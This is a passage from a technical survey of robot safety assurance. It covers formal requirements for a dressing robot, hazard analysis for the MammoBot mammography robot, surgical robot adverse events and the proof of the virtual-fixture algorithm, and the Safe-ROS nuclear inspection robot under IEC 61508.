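FRET needs exact timings, which English requirements often lack. One requirement called for corrective action in a "timely manner", which became "within 30 seconds". In another, "timely" became five time steps. The robot also had to detect possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from the expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments.

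People can challenge the numbers once they are stated. Thirty seconds may be acceptable for freeing a caught cuff, but it is far too long if the sleeve is twisting someone's shoulder. If there is one possible collision a day, a robot that detects 90% of possible collisions would miss about 36 a year.

Chakraborty and colleagues turned the 146 requirements into 117 distinct formal ones by splitting some and merging others. They split the recommendation for "User obstructs path" into three requirements: the robot must pause and remind the user to keep still when a collision is possible, alert the user who moves out of its range, and make an emergency stop when there is a risk of collision. The first was identical to a requirement from another stage of the task, where the user gets in the way of the gripper. They merged the two and kept links to both hazards, so that an engineer who wants to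 change the requirement can see every reason for it.

Merging requirements can also lose meaning. One source requirement was that the robot listen for the user's voice while playing audio, and another was that it stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which applies only once the robot has detected speech. A robot that never listens would satisfy that formula because it never detects speech.

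Of the 117 formal requirements, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before". The "before" requirements set an order, such as dressing the user correctly before reporting that the task is complete. They do not require the task to finish, so a robot that never completes the task would satisfy the dressing requirement.

### Checking whether one robot could meet them all

A set of requirements is realisable if some design could satisfy all of them together. To check this, FRET splits the set into groups of related requirements and runs a program called Kind 2. The check found a conflict between requirements for spoken commands. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky. Two others required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming, one when the command was incomplete and the other when background noise drowned it out. An incomplete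 command can also be ambiguous, and the robot cannot both confirm it immediately and try several means of communication first.

Chakraborty and colleagues rewrote the first requirement so that the robot must use several means of communication before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but did not report the result, so it is unclear whether the change worked. Like the other "before" requirements, the new wording sets an order but does not require the confirmation to take place, so the original duty to confirm is lost unless another requirement includes it.

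Kind 2 crashed on one group of safety requirements and ran out of time on two. Four more groups failed at the first time step because their starting conditions were incomplete. Three other categories of requirements had similar failures. The team checked each category separately, so the checks could not reveal a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement. The team also ignored the probabilities in requirements that included them.

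Even if a set of requirements is realisable, the actual robot may not satisfy it. In the tracking formula, "immediately" means in the same time step as the loss of tracking, but a time step in the logic has no fixed length. A gripper moving at 0.2 metres per second that brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds travels another 3 centimetres before it stops. Whether that distance is acceptable depends on measurements of the robot, the cloth and the user's arm, which the formula does not include.

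### Rechecking the risk during dressing

A snagged sleeve is a good candidate for run-time monitoring, because the chance of freeing it varies with the user and the jacket. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes software that estimates whether the dressing is likely to succeed. The software sits above a lower-level controller, which measures the force on the garment and responds to a snag by asking the user for help, changing the robot's path or abandoning the task.

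A model of the dressing task has ten states, including a possible snag, a request for help, a freed garment and an aborted task. It treats the probabilities of moving between states as unknowns. Before the robot starts work, a model checker derives formulas for the probability of reaching a given state. During dressing, the robot only has to insert its latest estimates of the unknowns into these formulas, which is much faster than running the model checker again.

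The estimates combine an initial value with what has happened since:

*p* = *c*/(*c* + *k*) × initial value + *k*/(*c* + *k*) × observed rate

Here *k* is the number of observations and *c* sets how much weight the initial value gets. Recent observations can count for more than old ones. Suppose engineers expect the robot to free a snag on 80% of attempts and set *c* to 10. If only one of the next five attempts succeeds, and all five count equally, the estimate falls to 60%. In a simplified case where the robot gives up after three failed attempts, the chance of giving up is (1 − *p*)³, so it rises from 0.8% to 6.4%. If the estimate fell to 50%, the chance of giving up would be 12.5%, and the robot would break a requirement to keep aborted tasks below 10%.

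That 10% limit on aborts is one of five requirements that Rafiq and colleagues took from the hazard analysis. Another was to complete the dressing at least 90% of the time. Their published model returns to the start after an abort, so with the settings they list it always completes the task eventually and meets the 90% requirement, however often it aborts. The limit on aborts is therefore the more useful test.

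Their analysis also marks some settings as safe that would break that limit. It counts a setting as safe if the probability that a snag worsens undetected is below 50%, but in the model every such event leads to an abort. The broader finding, that good help from the user can make up for poor automatic recovery and vice versa, does not depend on the 50% threshold.

An abort may also be the right response to a bad snag, so a limit on aborts reflects how useful the robot is as well as how safe. None of the five requirements limits the force on the user's body. The lower-level controller limits that force, and Rafiq and colleagues report that physical trials with simulated snags validated it. They evaluated the new software only by calculation, and their model covers only snagging and omits the continuous motion of the arm.

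### A robot that holds patients for breast scans

A hospital project has since used the same hazard methods. Its robot, MammoBot, has two arms that support patients who cannot hold the positions needed for an X-ray mammogram. Radiographers cannot hold the patients themselves because of the radiation. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, engineers and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association before looking for hazards.

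Their SHARD table has 77 entries across 18 steps and decisions. Five guide words at each would give 90, but some did not apply. For a patient's request to stop, the entries include these:

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Rated hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Speech recognition misses the request and the arms keep moving | High |
| Commission | The system mistakes another sound for a request and stops without need | Low |
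| Late | Slow processing delays the stop | High |
| Value | The stop reaches only some of the motors | High |

The original requirement was that the session stop immediately on request. After the analysis, Stefanakos and colleagues added that nobody may bypass the stop, and that it must apply to the whole system and use a high-priority channel separate from the screen and its software. The revised requirement is more useful because engineers can test each part.

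The team used STPA and found 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, plus seven general errors such as misreading an indicator or trusting the automation too much. Radiographers tended to approve a step too soon or miss a warning, while patients tended to move unexpectedly or find it hard to report discomfort. The team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. One new requirement makes the robot wait a minimum period after the patient changes posture before it plans a movement or allows an X-ray.

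The ratings depend on judgement. Stefanakos and colleagues rated a failure to repeat a poor image as high, because the patient may lose a useful diagnosis. They rated ending the session before taking every image as low, although this also leaves the radiologist without an image they need. They say their results are a starting point for design and testing and do not show that the robot is safe. So far they have tried the prototype on a 50-kilogram mannequin and a member of the research team.

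### The standard for personal care robots

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), is the main safety standard for robots that assist people outside factories. It covers in particular mobile servants, which fetch and carry; physical assistants, which help a person move or act; and person carriers. Unlike the early factory standards, it was meant for machines that touch untrained people. It requires designers to reduce risk in the same order as in Guide 51.

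ISO 13482 is less helpful on numerical limits. ISO warned in the 2014 edition that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts yet existed. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues also argue that the standards assume predictable actions and offer no guidance on contact that is continuous and intended. ISO 13482 does include physical contact in its scope, so their complaint seems to be about a lack of detail. Integrators of factory arms can look up a force limit for a trapped hand, but designers of dressing robots need to know how hard a sleeve may pull on a stiff shoulder, and for how long.

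ISO marked the 2014 edition for revision in July 2021. The replacement, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has a wider scope that covers service robots for personal and commercial use, and its safety requirements account for the conditions of physical contact. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025, but the 2014 edition was still the published version in August 2026.

ISO says the draft excludes medical applications, so MammoBot would need medical-device standards. A dressing robot could come under either set of standards, depending on whether its maker sells it as household help or as treatment for a disability, so Delgado Bellamy and colleagues want the two sets to refer to each other.

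### Whether a hazard list can be complete for a home

Guide words help a team cover every step in its flowchart, but not anything the flowchart leaves out. The flowchart for the dressing robot assumed that the user would follow the planned sequence. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues had one researcher carry out the analysis and another look for its weaknesses. They concluded that the analysis did not properly cover pets, relatives and other people who might enter the robot's workspace. It considered how they might distract or injure the user, but not how the robot might injure them.

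Adding a dog and a grandchild to the table would help, but the combinations soon become unmanageable. The 146 hazards already make 10,585 pairs. At two minutes per pair, a team would need about 350 hours, without considering any changes to the furniture.

Some harms build up slowly. A robot that repeatedly misunderstands its user may only annoy them on any one day, but after a month they may stop trusting it or start ignoring its warnings. Too much help could make a person more dependent. Engineers may not recognise these effects, so Delgado Bellamy and colleagues recommend involving clinicians. They also recommend adding a guide word such as "periodically" to prompt the team to ask what happens when an action repeats for weeks.

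A safety case can instead narrow its claim, for example to a seated user, one type of jacket, and a room with a carer present and no animals. That makes a nearly complete list more plausible, but nobody enforces these conditions in a home, where the carer may leave to answer the door or the user may ask for a different coat.

Observation can reveal hazards that experts do not anticipate. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) used trials in which people dressed other people to refine the requirements from its hazard analysis. Such trials show how people move and where cloth catches, but they may hide hazards that a robot would create, because a human helper eases off without thinking when the other person winces.

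Designers can also protect against causes of harm that nobody listed by limiting their effects. A limit on the gripper's pulling force applies whether the sleeve has caught on a watch or a chair. But the robot measures force at the gripper, while injury depends on how much pressure reaches the body, where, and for how long. A narrow cuff can concentrate a modest pull on one finger, so designers still need a model of how cloth transmits force to the body, and tests to show that the model is accurate.

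## Surgical robots under a surgeon's control

A surgical robot holds or moves instruments on or inside a patient. The surgeon controls every movement of most of these robots, so the robots decide very little, but a wrong movement can kill the patient. They are therefore a test case for whether the risk of severe harm is enough to justify mathematical proof when a robot has little autonomy.

### Levels of autonomy in surgery

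In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed each robot on a five-level scale. The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 below follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
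|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one surgical task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Also works out a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

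The da Vinci robot is at level 1, because its instruments move only when a surgeon at a console moves the controls. TSolution One, at level 3, plans how to shape a bone for a knee or hip implant and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. TSolution One would count as partially autonomous on Fisher and colleagues' general scale, since somebody has to be ready to intervene at once.

Authors disagree about how autonomous such machines are. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine carries out the whole sequence once the surgeon has approved the plan. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment, avoids some of this confusion by describing a system by four functions: generating, selecting, executing and monitoring options. TSolution One generates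 and executes a plan, while the surgeon approves it and monitors the cutting.

### What goes wrong in practice

The FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, found 10,624 reports about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, a period in which US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. These were the main types of malfunction that affected patients, and some reports fall into more than one:

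| Problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing, or damage to an instrument's tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved or switched on or off unintentionally, or did not work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Loss of video, or a blurred image | 275 | 18 | 0 |

A proof about the control software would not prevent the problems in the first two rows, which come from worn, broken or badly insulated instruments. The system errors, by contrast, occur when the robot's own safety mechanisms detect a fault. In 62% of these cases the surgical team had to finish the operation without the robot. Stopping a factory arm usually ends the danger, but when a surgical robot stops, the patient still has open incisions and the surgeon may have to remove the instruments without being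 able to feel the tissue.

Manufacturers and distributors, which are legally required to report, sent 98% of the reports, and the other 2% were voluntary. Even so, many events are missing. The database records malfunctions in 0.46% of procedures, while hospitals that published their own figures found an average of 3%. The rate of reports roughly doubled in 2013, but this does not show that the robots became less safe, because the manufacturer had recently changed its reporting practices and robotic surgery was in the news.

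The number of deaths is also hard to interpret. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports made before 2013. Half attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to a mistake by the surgeon or staff, while 31% gave no cause. The database cannot show whether the same patients would have done better with conventional surgery.

Later studies are narrower. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports on hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, and 56% of the events were hardware failures during surgery. Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021), in *Robotic stapler use*, attributed 31 complications of at least moderate severity since 2014 to robotic staplers. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, published in July 2026, still treats the 2000–2013 study as the most comprehensive.

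### Searching for failures of control

Many accidents have several causes. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot raised an unrecoverable error. The team had inadequate training for such errors, and the surgeon chose to move the camera by hand instead of abandoning the robot. The operation ran very long and the patient was injured. A list of component failures would include the electronic part but omit the inadequate training and the surgeon's decision.

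Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. The dressing and mammography teams used it mainly to find human errors. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied it to the machine itself, RAVEN II, an open-source research robot that a surgeon operates from a console over a network.

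The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent. For RAVEN II, these were the patient's death, an injury or complication, and damage to the robot. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to a loss: an arm moves to the wrong place, at the wrong speed or at the wrong time; the arms collide or come under stress; or the robot stops responding during surgery.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back. The surgeon's console sends commands to the control software, which drives the motors. A separate safety processor controls the brakes. The software and the safety processor each keep a record of whether the robot is in emergency stop, initialising, waiting with the foot pedal up, or operating with the pedal down. They compare records every millisecond over a USB link.

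**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or for the wrong duration, or have the machine fail to follow it. The RAVEN II table includes these entries:

| Command | When it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Move the motors | The target is far from the arm's current position | The arm jumps |
| Move the motors | The software's record says "pedal up" but the safety processor's says "pedal down" | The arm moves when it should be still |
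| Apply the brakes | The pedal is down and nobody has asked for a stop | The robot stops responding |
| Release the brakes | The surgeon has pressed stop | The arm keeps moving |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, they ask how each unsafe action could happen. The two records might disagree because of a fault in the USB link, a software error or a missing message.

Alemzadeh and colleagues then put such faults into the real robot's software, in 45 scenarios and 2,146 runs. Most had no effect or left incomplete data. In one scenario, however, corrupted USB data made the software record an emergency stop that had not happened. The software then stopped sending the regular signal that shows it is working, which led the safety processor to apply a real emergency stop. An analysis of component failures could list the bad USB data, but analysts would still have to trace its effect through two programs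 that were both working as designed.

The control structure also showed where monitoring was missing, which a list of failing parts could not do. RAVEN II's original specification required the safety processor to monitor the motors and brakes, but the finished robot gave it no feedback from either, and no hardware checked the motor commands. When the researchers inserted a constant false value into those commands, both arms jumped so abruptly that their cables broke. Nothing monitored the start-up movement either, and in one test an instrument overshot its position and hit the floor of the surgical field.

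Alemzadeh and colleagues did not do a component-failure analysis of RAVEN II for comparison, so the advantage of STPA here is inferred from the examples. A careful engineer using another method might also have noticed the missing feedback.

### Proving that a tool stays within its boundaries

Surgeons working at the base of the skull cut close to nerves and arteries. At Johns Hopkins University, an experimental robot and the surgeon hold the tool together. The robot measures the force the surgeon applies and moves the tool at a speed proportional to it. Before the operation, the surgeon marks flat boundaries, called virtual fixtures, around the area where the tool may go. When the tool comes within a distance *D* of a boundary, the robot slows it, keeping its speed toward the boundary proportional to the distance left. The surgeon guides the tool, but the software can override the surgeon's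 movements at the boundary.

The original team had tested the robot on a cadaver. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) set out to prove that the tool could never cross a boundary, whatever the surgeon did.

This needs a logic for hybrid systems, which combine software that acts in steps with physical motion that is continuous. In differential dynamic logic, a model alternates between the two. The software sets some values, and then a differential equation describes how the tool moves until the software acts again. A simple model from Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, has a single boundary at position 0. The tool is at distance *p*, the surgeon pushes with force *f*, and *g* converts force into speed:

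| Situation | Rate at which *p* changes |
|---|---|
| The surgeon pushes away from the boundary | *g* × *f* |
| The surgeon pushes towards it from at least *D* away | *g* × *f* |
| The surgeon pushes towards it from less than *D* away | *g* × *f* × *p*/*D* |

The safety property, *p* ≥ 0 → [robot] *p* ≥ 0, means that if the tool starts on the safe side, it stays there at every moment of every possible run. In the model, *f* can take any value each time the software acts, so the proof has to cover every push.

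The model repeats indefinitely, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a fact that stays true from one repetition to the next. Here the invariant is *p* ≥ 0. The prover must show that it holds at the start and that each repetition preserves it. Close to the boundary, a steady push of strength *F* gives *p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*gFt*/*D*), where *p*₀ is the starting distance. The distance shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, however hard or long the surgeon pushes. In more complicated models, the prover reduces the goal to statements about real numbers, which a computer program can prove or disprove.

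### The flaws and the redesign

The simple proof is correct, but it assumes the software responds instantly, and the real controller could take up to 18.2 milliseconds. Suppose *D* is 1 millimetre, the tool is 0.5 millimetres from the boundary, and the surgeon's push would move it at 60 millimetres per second in free space. The robot halves the speed to 30 millimetres per second, but in 18.2 milliseconds the tool still travels 0.55 millimetres and crosses the boundary. Whether this could happen on the actual robot depends on its speed limit and the width of the slow zone. Kouskoulas and colleagues changed the algorithm to predict where the tool will be by the next response, and proved the new version safe for one boundary.

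With several boundaries, the proof failed and produced a counterexample. The algorithm dealt with each boundary in turn by removing part of the tool's motion towards it. Where two boundaries met at an acute angle, the correction for one could push the tool through the other. The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but did not know whether it mattered.

For example, the tool is in the corner where a horizontal floor meets a ceiling that slopes up to the right at 30 degrees. The surgeon pushes left and down.

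| Stage | Leftward speed (mm/s) | Downward speed (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's push | 10 | 10 |
| After the correction for the floor | 10 | 0 |
| After the correction for the ceiling | 7.5 | 4.3 |

The first correction removes the downward motion, but the tool is now moving into the ceiling. The second correction removes that motion, which sends the tool down through the floor.

The new algorithm multiplies the tool's whole velocity by a number between 0 and 1. This slows the tool without changing its direction, so a correction for one boundary cannot undo the correction for another. In the corner above, the tool stops. The disadvantage is that the boundary feels sticky, because pushing towards it also slows sideways movement.

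Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the new algorithm safe in three dimensions for any number of flat boundaries at any angles. The proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. It depends on several assumptions, each of which could fail in an operating theatre:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The controller responds within its stated maximum delay | The computer is busy with another task |
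| Speed is proportional to force | The real robot uses a more complicated, exponential relationship |
| Force changes at a constant rate between responses | The surgeon's hand slips |
| The model has the tool's exact position | The tracking system is a millimetre out |
| The boundaries enclose only tissue that is safe to cut | Tissue shifts after the scan |
| The tool starts on the safe side | Somebody switches the boundaries on too late |

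The proof also covers the algorithm, not the program that runs on the robot. *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* describes a separate proof for software that passes data between parts of a surgical system. Surgeons still have to try the controls to see whether they can work with them.

Proofs of this kind remain uncommon. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems*, which proves that a controller can keep a tool within a set distance of a beating heart, says most formal methods cannot handle the complexity of surgical robots. The virtual fixtures were a good candidate for proof because surgeons can place any number of planes at any angle, and tests could not cover every arrangement. The effort is worthwhile because the patient could be killed, but proof does not help with a snapped instrument or a poorly trained team.

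### How the FDA clears surgical robots

The FDA puts all current surgical robots in Class II, its class for moderate-risk devices, even though a mistake with one can be fatal. The precedent is AESOP, a robot for positioning an endoscope, which the agency cleared in 1993. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the basis that the surgeon controls them directly and continuously and is responsible for safety.

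Of the 49 robots in the 2024 review, 44 went through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer has to show, mainly through non-clinical tests, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The other five had no suitable predecessor and used the De Novo pathway, in which the FDA classifies a new type of device according to its risk. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding pathway, and some commentators expect the FDA to require it for robots at levels 4 and 5.

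Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. They also warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device is equivalent to the one before it, but the small changes add up to a device very different from the first. Three robots had machine-learning features that were listed on their makers' websites but not in their FDA summaries.

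Manufacturers also follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which recommends identifying hazards and defining safety requirements. According to Alemzadeh and colleagues, the version current in 2015 did not consider fault-injection tests like those on RAVEN II, although the equivalent standard for cars recommended them. In 2013, Kouskoulas and Platzer said that formal verification could change how regulators evaluate new devices (Medical Xpress, 2013). The 2024 review still describes a regulatory system based on equivalence, testing and, for a minority of robots, clinical data.

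### When the surgeon lets go

In July 2025, Finn and colleagues reported in *SRT-H* that a robot had performed part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside a living body, without human intervention. One learned component chose the next step, such as correcting a mistake, and put it into words. Another turned the words into movement. The robot had learned from videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. The procedure involves 17 tasks, including placing clips and cutting, according to The Robot Report. Donlon reports that the robot was slower than a human surgeon.

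Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive for such a long sequence, but it is weak evidence of safety. If the attempts were independent, a robot with a true success rate of 69% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one operation in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 successes in a row. The attempts were also on dead tissue, which does not bleed or move with breathing.

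*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests robots trained to manage the thread while a surgeon stitches, and calls this help a feasible goal. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) describes a single learned system that turns camera images directly into movements, without the intermediate stages that engineers could otherwise test separately.

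The current safety case relies on the surgeon to review every automated action and correct errors as they develop. A surgeon who only supervises can still intervene, but would do so later. If the tool moves at 10 millimetres per second and the surgeon takes one second to notice and react, the tool travels a centimetre before the surgeon intervenes. In that case, an STPA team would have to treat the learned component as the main controller and ask what inputs it receives, what it could get wrong and what feedback would reveal the error.

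The proof about virtual fixtures allows for any force on the tool, so it would still apply if a learned component supplied that force instead of a surgeon, as long as the other assumptions hold. But it would cover only the tissue outside the boundaries. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon must clip the duct that leads to the gallbladder and leave the nearby bile duct alone. Both may lie inside the area where the robot has to work, so evidence that it picks the right one would have to come from trials on many different patients' anatomy.

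## An inspection robot in a nuclear plant

Nuclear sites need regular inspections in rooms where radiation, contamination or weak structures could harm people. A robot that drives itself through such a room has conditional autonomy, because its operator can look away but must respond when it signals that it needs help. Few people are nearby, so the main danger is that the robot hits equipment. In the worst case, it could damage equipment that contains radioactive material and cause a release.

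*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a prototype for routine inspection at a UK nuclear site. The UK plans to decommission 17 old sites, and one of them, Sellafield, accounts for about 85% of the country's nuclear waste.

### The inspection task

The prototype uses a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled commercial robot made by AgileX. It has to visit three inspection points in a mapped room, avoid obstacles and return to where it started. Its programs exchange messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free software framework common in research and industry.

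A laser scanner on the robot measures distances in three dimensions, and one program flattens these into a two-dimensional scan. Another program compares the scan with the stored map to estimate the robot's position. A third plans a path and sends velocity commands to the motors. The position estimate and the path are both approximate, so sensor noise or an unexpected object can bring the robot too close to a wall even when every program works as intended.

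### Limits on AI in nuclear robots

Nuclear standards and regulators demand strong evidence that a system meets its safety requirements, which is hard to provide for some kinds of AI. Luckcuck, drawing on the UK research project Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN), distinguishes symbolic AI, which uses explicit statements and rules, from learned components such as neural networks. Engineers can inspect rules and often prove things about them. Learned components are much harder to inspect, but they suit tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as recognising an object in an image.

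Luckcuck advises using symbolic AI for high-level decisions, confining learned components to the tasks that need them, and designing the system so that their errors cannot spread. On an inspection robot, a neural network might detect corrosion in photographs while explicit rules determine whether the robot enters a room. He also wants hazard assessments to include ethical hazards, meaning possible psychological, social or environmental harm. He suggests fitting a recorder for sensor data and internal states so that investigators can check the robot's decisions after a failure.

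Benjumea and colleagues say that safety systems need to be verifiable, independent and diverse, citing the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance on computer-based safety systems. Engineers build a diverse safety system differently from the controller, so that one mistake is unlikely to disable both. Before anyone could use the prototype on a UK site, the site's licensee or the regulator would also have to accept the verification tools.

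IEC 61513 is the international standard for control systems in nuclear power plants. Its third edition (IEC, 2026) replaces the 2011 edition. According to *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), IEC 61513 emphasises rigorous development and verification, and the more general IEC 61508 recommends formal methods depending on how critical a component is.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions in any industry. According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, the standard defines its four safety integrity levels (SILs) on two scales. The first measures dangerous failures per hour, for functions that are needed often or all the time, and the second measures the probability that a rarely needed function fails when it is needed. The University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) gives the figures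 for the second scale.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures in continuous use | Probability of failure when needed | Formal proof of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 11 to 114 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | No recommendation |
| SIL 2 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Recommended |
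| SIL 4 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | 11,400 to 114,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Highly recommended |

Suppose an inspection robot without an automatic stop would hit a critical pipe once in 20 years, and the site will accept one such collision in 10,000 years. The stop may then fail at most once in every 500 times the robot needs it, which requires SIL 2. If the possible release were worse, the site might accept only one collision in 100,000 years, and the stop would need SIL 3. But even if a collision could cause a disaster, the stop may need only a modest SIL if the robot rarely gets into a dangerous position.

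The last column of the table shows the clearest link in any general standard between possible harm and mathematical proof. As Fisher and colleagues note, IEC 61508 recommends formal methods at every level except the lowest. It does not require them, even at SIL 4, but a team that leaves out a highly recommended technique should record its reasons and agree them with the assessor.

*The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) describes a stricter standard for safety-critical software, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued in draft in 1989. The full version of 1997 required formal methods, but a later version recommended civil standards instead, including IEC 61508. Repeated attempts to make IEC 61508 require formal methods for SIL 4 software have failed because major European companies opposed the change.

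### What counts as using formal methods

The recommendation is also vague. In IEC 61508, "formal methods" covers any mathematical or logical technique for specifying, designing or verifying software, according to a technical specification from IEC (2024). A team could follow the recommendation by proving that its design meets the requirements, or by only writing the requirements in logic. The same document warns that software developed with the recommended methods may still fail while running.

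Peter Ladkin criticises the standard's wording in *The Use of Formal Methods*. He imagines a company that gives the verification to a summer intern who is learning the tool. She may misunderstand the requirements, or the company may change the design after she has checked it. The company could still claim to have used formal methods. More broadly, he complains that the standard mostly regulates how engineers develop software, although nobody has reliably shown that a given process produces good software. He wants the standard to require specific results, such as proofs that the design meets the safety requirements and that the source code matches the design.

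The 2024 specification moves in this direction by defining an "assurance point" as two items, such as a design and its source code, together with a mathematically provable property relating them. An assessor can ask for the proof at each point, which is more useful than asking whether the company used formal methods.

As of October 2026, the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. National standards bodies have had the final draft of the third edition since the summer, and the vote on it is due to close on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) says that the new Part 3, on software, clarifies the requirements for formal methods throughout development and refers to the 2024 specification. The scope of the new Part 1 includes a clarification on artificial intelligence (IEC, 2026).

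### A small safety system over a complex controller

IEC 61508 sets its levels for safety functions, so engineers can leave a complicated controller at a lower level if a separate function keeps the risk acceptable and the controller cannot interfere with it. Safe-ROS takes this approach, leaving the navigation software unverified and adding a small safety system that monitors the robot and can override it. The prototype enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

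| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scanner measures distances, and a ROS program flattens them into a scan | Tests |
| A Java program records "too close" if the smallest distance is under 5 centimetres | Tests |
| A decision-making program responds to "too close" with a stop message | Model checking, and tests |
| An interceptor replaces the navigation software's velocity commands with zero | Theorem proving on a model of the code, and tests |
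| The motors bring the robot to a halt | Tests |

Benjumea and colleagues want the controller and the safety system to have separate computers and sensors in a finished system. In their prototype, both run on the same hardware and use the same scanner, so dirt on the scanner could blind both. The safety system also relies on the flattened scan, which an unverified program produces. If that program leaves out a pipe that hangs at an unusual height, neither system will detect it. However, the two systems use different programming languages, which makes a shared software mistake less likely.

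Another weakness is how the prototype sends its stop signal. The safety system sends a message only when it detects danger, and normal driving resumes when no new stop messages arrive. If the safety program crashes or its link breaks, the interceptor receives nothing, just as it would if the path were clear, and the robot keeps driving. The invented workshop robot had the same fault until its scanner began to send a regular "clear" message and the robot stopped whenever that message didn't arrive.

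### Model checking a program that makes decisions

The decision-making program in Safe-ROS is an agent built from beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a stored statement, such as "the route is clear", which may be false. A desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, looks for a plan that fits its beliefs and goals, and carries out the next action.

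For example, an agent with the goal of inspecting a tank might have these two plans:

| Plan | When it applies | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The agent believes that the route is clear | Drive to the tank |
| Retreat | The agent believes that radiation is high | Return to the door |

The engineers want the agent never to drive to the tank while it believes radiation is high. The agent can hold both beliefs, either one or neither, and a model checker tries all four combinations. If the agent always chooses the first plan that applies, the checker finds a counterexample in which the agent holds both beliefs and drives to the tank. The engineers can then allow the first plan only when the agent does not believe radiation is high. A person could easily miss such a combination if the agent had dozens of beliefs and plans.

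Benjumea and colleagues wrote their agent in Gwendolen, a language for programming such agents, and checked it with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF runs the agent's own program and explores every path it can take, so the engineers don't need to write a separate model that might differ from the real agent. They must still replace the sensors with a simple environment that supplies possible beliefs.

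The Safe-ROS agent has no goals and only one plan. When it acquires the belief "too close", it sends the stop message and adds the belief "stopped". The team checked this property:

□(B(too close) → ◇B(stopped))

B means that the agent believes the statement in brackets, and ◇ means "now or at some later time". The formula requires that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. AJPF verified this property.

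The proof covers how the agent responds to its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. If the scanner fails to detect a glass panel, the agent never believes that it is too close, so the robot can hit the panel without violating the property. The belief "stopped" can also be false, because the agent adds it after sending the message, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. If the message never arrived, the robot would drive on and the property would still hold.

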